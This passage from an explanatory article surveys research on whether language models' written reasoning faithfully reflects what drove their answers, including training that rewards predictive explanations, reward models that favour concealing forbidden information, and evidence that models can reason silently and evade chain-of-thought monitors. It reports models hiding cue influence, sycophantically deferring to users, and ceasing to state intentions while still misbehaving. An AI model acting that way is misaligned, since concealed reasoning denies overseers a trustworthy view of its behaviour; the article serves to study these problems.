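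However, in some cases where a model did not mention the cue, the cue may not have influenced its answer. The dataset includes both sides of every preference, so a model that ignored the cue but always took a side would match it about half the time. The actual match rates were between 43% and 58%, depending on the type of cue. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping only cases in which the same model took no firm position without the cue. Even so, some matches may be coincidences, and if cues from tools influence answers less often, coincidences could account for part of the gap.

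The tool call was also artificial, because the researchers wrote it into the transcript before the model began to reason. A model that had chosen to search for the information might discuss it more openly. The finding is still a warning for grounding rewards, which check the claims an agent makes about its documents but don't penalise it for leaving out information from them that changed its answer.

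### Reasoning without writing

Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were too easy to require written reasoning, and suggested that a model might be unable to hide its real reasons on harder tasks. But models can answer increasingly hard questions without writing out their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Its accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

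One of these properties is the need to reason in writing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.

The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models get better at reasoning without written steps as their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains.

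A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still rely on written reasoning when it produces it, so these results don't show that newer models' written reasoning has no effect. But this ability makes it easier for an agent to settle on an answer internally and then earn a grounding reward with a well-supported explanation that didn't affect the answer. Cutting or editing the explanation could show that the answer didn't depend on it, but couldn't recover the reasoning the agent never wrote. Changing the evidence can still show whether the documents influenced the answer, even if the agent writes no reasoning.

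## Rewarding explanations that predict what the model will do

The hint experiments and other causal tests measure a model after training. A training program can also use such tests. It can change the input, check whether the model's answer changes, and reward reasoning that would have led a reader to expect that result.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses a second model, called the simulator, to read the first model's reasoning and predict how that model would answer an altered question. The training rewards the reasoning when the prediction is right. The reward doesn't depend on what the model relies on, so the model may defer to the user as much as before, as long as its reasoning shows that it does.

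### One round of training

Suppose the ferry question comes with the museum page and a remark from the user: "I think it was the Birch." Hase and Potts call such a remark a cue. Training then works as follows:

1. A program makes an altered version of the question, without the remark.
2. The model answers both versions. Here it answers "the Birch" with the remark and "the Alder" without it, so the remark changed its answer.
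3. The simulator reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer to the altered version. It also makes a prediction without seeing the reasoning, as a baseline.
4. If the reasoning led to a wrong prediction, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it. The copy knows both answers. Its instructions are to argue first for the answer given without the cue, then to state that the cue changed its mind. It has ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
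5. The optimiser makes reasoning that led to correct predictions more probable, and reasoning that misled the simulator less probable.

The program repeats steps 2 to 5 for up to six rounds, because the model's behaviour can change as it learns. These are four possible outcomes for the ferry question:

| User suggests | Answer with remark | Answer without remark | Reasoning | Simulator predicts |
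|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | Birch | Alder | Never mentions the remark | Birch (wrong) |
| Birch | Birch | Alder | "The page favours the Alder, but I'll go with the user" | Alder (right) |
| Alder | Alder | Alder | Relies on the museum page | Alder (right) |
| Alder | Alder | Alder | "I'd have said the Birch, but I'll go with the user" | Birch (wrong) |

The last row prevents the model from earning rewards by attributing every answer to the cue. The sufficiency verifier in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment had no comparable protection against padding.

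Apart from a small constant for numerical stability, the loss for one pair of examples is

$$-R \log p(\text{good}) - 0.4\,R \log\bigl(1 - p(\text{bad})\bigr)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a whole text, and $R$ is larger when the reasoning changed the simulator's prediction for better or worse. If the program applies this formula literally, the second term does almost nothing, because any particular long text has a tiny probability and the logarithm is then close to zero. Hase and Potts did find that replacing 0.4 with 0.1 or 1 made little difference. The model may therefore learn mostly by imitating good examples, including the rewritten ones.

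### Large gains with planted cues

The experiments used gpt-oss-120b and three Qwen3 models, on questions with two possible answers. Training included six cues, such as a professor's opinion or a fake comment marking the correct option, and six others appeared only in tests. The training cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answer on 35% of general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark.

Since most answers don't change, a simulator could be accurate by always predicting no change. Hase and Potts therefore report the geometric mean of the simulator's accuracy on influenced answers and its accuracy on uninfluenced ones. Guessing by coin toss would score 50 on this measure.

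| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, cues used in training | 34 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, new cues | 35 | 70 |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU, new cues | 35 | 61 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Science questions, not used in training | 55 | 90 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medical exam questions, not used in training | 25 | 72 |
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, cues against an answer | 53 | 57 |

On four other datasets, gpt-oss-120b gained 31 to 48 points. On one of them, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator identified 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. (Those rates would imply a gain of about 57 points, which is outside the stated range.) The simulator given only the answers did not improve, so the gains came from the reasoning text. Accuracy on the questions themselves usually fell by one or two points.

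In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut that her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted her opinion but justified answering "no" by saying the offence was minor. After training, it called the act inconsiderate, said it would normally answer "yes", and added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It then answered "no". The model is as sycophantic as before, but a reader can now see the sycophancy in its explanation.

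Asking Qwen3-235B for faithful reasoning, by describing the test in its prompt, raised its score by 11 points, while training raised it by 36. Without the rewriting step, reinforcement learning took more than ten hours to reach a score that the full method reached in two, and it levelled off at about 67 on new cues, compared with 81 for the full method.

### Small gains on ordinary questions

Training clearly failed for the cues in the last row of the table, which argue against an option, for example by marking it as incorrect. The model learned its training examples perfectly but barely improved on new questions, even though they contained the same four cues. Hase and Potts suggest that language models handle negation badly.

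The method also helped little when the altered question differed from the original by more than a removed cue. A language model wrote related questions by, for example, reversing the original or strengthening its evidence. The program kept only those on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator would need the reasoning. Training raised the simulator's accuracy by about two points. On two of four datasets, the reasoning became more useful, and its advantage over the answer alone rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3.0 on the other. On the other two datasets, the simulator improved without seeing the reasoning, so the model's answers had only become more predictable. There was no gain on MMLU.

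In one successful case, which resembles a grounding problem, the model had to decide whether "a man with a backpack looks upon white objects on the ground" implies that he is hiking. It answered no, reasoning that he might be on a street. The simulator therefore expected a different answer when the altered sentence put him on a mountain trail, but the model still said no. After training, the model reasoned that he might only be standing there, which is also possible on a trail, and the simulator predicted its answer correctly.

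A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why such gains are rare. They moved the cue into the altered question, so the model had to describe in advance how it would respond to a cue it had not seen. It guessed which cue to discuss. Ordinary questions can change in many more ways, so a search agent explaining its answer about the ferries can't predict whether the simulator's case will have a different date, a missing page or a less reliable source.

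Training on cues also did not make models more predictable on ordinary questions, nor did training on ordinary questions make them more predictable on questions with cues. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites the gap between gains of 35 and 2 points as evidence that results with planted hints may overstate how well a method works in general. That seems right, although the two gains were measured differently.

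### When a reward model prefers concealment

Ordinary preference training can make explanations less accurate. A reward model scores the text of a response, so it can detect that the model broke an instruction only if the response admits it. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, built two tasks in which the model can therefore earn a higher reward by concealing information it used.

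In the first task, the model solves an algebra problem. Its prompt includes a "math book" that contains the solution, but the model is told not to use the book's solutions. In the second, it chooses "he" or "she" for a sentence that mentions a profession, and is told not to rely on stereotypes. To see what influenced an answer, the researchers replace the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person", and run the model again.

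The reward model they examined gave high scores to correct answers that didn't mention the book and lower scores to those in which the model admitted using it. One of the two ways the team used reward models was to choose the best of 16 responses, without any training. On the pronoun task, this raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4% when the profession was present, but only from 49.1% to 51.5% when it was not. The reward model was therefore selecting responses that relied on the profession. The mathematics result is less clear, because accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% with the solution available but rose more without it, from 56.4% to 78.6%.

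The other use of the reward model was to train Llama-3.1-8B. The reward model ranked ten of Llama's responses to each question, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained Llama to prefer the highest-ranked response to the lowest-ranked. DPO needs no reward during training beyond these rankings.

Ferreira and colleagues then gave the reward model information about causes. If removing the solution or the profession changed the answer, a program added a disclaimer to the response before the reward model scored it, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." A stricter version added it only if the original answer was also the one that the forbidden information favoured, and the new answer was not. The table gives the share of unfaithful explanations, meaning that the model gave the favoured answer only when the forbidden information was present and didn't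 acknowledge using it:

| Training | Mathematics, 27B reward model | Mathematics, 8B reward model | Pronouns, 27B reward model | Pronouns, 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 24.8% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 27.2% | 25.7% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Disclaimer if the answer changed | 28.3% | 24.5% | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Stricter disclaimer | 23.6% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 7.4% |

Ordinary training clearly made explanations less faithful on the pronoun task with the larger reward model, but adding the disclaimers made them more faithful than they were before training. The other effects of ordinary training here were small. When the team instead took a majority vote over 16 answers, ordinary training raised the unfaithful share on mathematics from 27.2% to about 34% with either reward model. The stricter disclaimer lowered it only to about 32%.

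The measure also picks up some noise. Before training, the model answered 74.8% of the mathematics problems correctly with the solution and 56.7% without it, a difference of 18.1 points. It was right only with the solution on 24.8% of problems, so it must have been right only without it on at least 6.7%. The solution is unlikely to have caused those errors, so some answers probably change whenever the prompt does. The stricter disclaimer filters out part of this noise, but it requires knowing the right answer.

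The program adds the disclaimer whether or not the response already acknowledges using the forbidden information, so the disclaimer mainly penalises using that information rather than directly rewarding honesty. Consistent with this, on the pronoun task with the larger reward model, the simpler disclaimer reduced the profession's effect on stereotypical answers from 17.6 to 9.8 points, while the share of responses acknowledging a stereotype rose only from 25.8% to 31.2%. The method made explanations more faithful partly by reducing the model's use of the forbidden information, which left less to disclose. Counterfactual simulation training, by contrast, mostly changed the explanations rather than the answers.

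Adding the disclaimer to every response had little effect, so its benefit came from the causal information and not just its wording. To use the method elsewhere, someone would need to know which influence to test for and how to remove it cleanly.

### Changing the words but not the behaviour

Any reward on reasoning text, including a grounding reward, risks changing what a model writes without changing what it does. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models for bad reasoning led them to stop stating their intentions, but they continued to misbehave.

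One reply is to reward text that matches the model's behaviour, whatever the text admits. Under counterfactual simulation training, a model loses reward for concealing a cue's influence but not for admitting it. The results with planted cues test this reply. Hase and Potts also compared their method with an earlier one that trains models only on reasoning with added admissions. Their method raised the score by 27 points, compared with 5 for the earlier one, and led to fewer false claims of influence.

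In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on general descriptions of behaviour. They first trained a model to write sequences of coin flips for named coins, each with its own bias. They then rewarded it for stating biases under which its own flips were likely. For coins left out of this reward, the fit between stated and actual biases rose from an $R^2$ of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. In a second experiment, a model described which requests it would refuse, and an outside model used the descriptions to predict its refusals. Correct predictions rose from 36% to 92%.

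Training can also make a model's explanations match its behaviour by changing the behaviour. Pres and colleagues did this deliberately. They held a model's stated rules fixed and trained it to follow them, which reduced its failures on a test of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%. But training can change behaviour in unwanted ways. Counterfactual simulation training usually gives the most weight to examples where a cue changed the answer. Too much weight on these examples teaches the model to follow cues more often, as well as to admit when it does. Hase and Potts chose a weight that kept how often large models followed cues roughly constant.

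Training explanations also have to match the model's current behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) varied the share of training explanations that did. When at least 70% matched, the model's own explanations tracked its changing behaviour, but at 60% or below they became unreliable. This is a good reason to rerun the model in every round, as Hase and Potts do.

A more cautious approach is to keep some reasoning out of training. OpenAI recommends against strong training pressure on the reasoning of its most advanced models, so that monitors can still learn from it. Developers could then train a separate explanation that the model gives after its answer. Karvonen and colleagues tried something close to this by asking models whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed their behaviour, and training only the reply to that follow-up question. In one version, they added a penalty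 for drifting from the original model on ordinary conversations, and the model's other outputs hardly changed. But the models answered without a chain of thought, so nobody has tested whether untrained reasoning stays informative when developers train an explanation alongside it.

The training data came from edits to real conversations. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Models trained to predict the effects of such edits also got better at predicting the effects of edits to new conversations. When Karvonen and colleagues instead trained models to write full explanations, the explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the trained models confidently predicted effects that often didn't occur.

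The remaining reply is to hold back a test that the reward never uses, which has had varying results. Hase and Potts held back cues and whole datasets, and most of their gains carried over to these. Karvonen and colleagues used planted hints only for testing. Before training, Qwen3-8B reported that practically every answer depended on the hint. After training, when the hint was a user's opinion, it identified 82% of real influences and wrongly reported influence in 9% of the other cases. On MMLU, it identified 83% of real influences but wrongly reported influence in 53% of the other cases. A much larger Qwen model reported almost no false influences, but it identified only 11% of real ones when the hint was a user's opinion and 45% on MMLU.

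A different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, so the trained models had probably learned general facts about how a model responds to edits and had no special access to their own reasoning. An explanation that predicts behaviour may be useful to a reader even if it had no part in producing the answer.

Interrupting or editing the trained reasoning would test whether it contributed to the answer, but neither Hase and Potts nor Ferreira and colleagues report doing this. Neither team trained an agent that searches. For such an agent, a suitable test to hold back from training would be to replace the retrieved documents, as Chen and colleagues did with MedAgent-R1, and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies.
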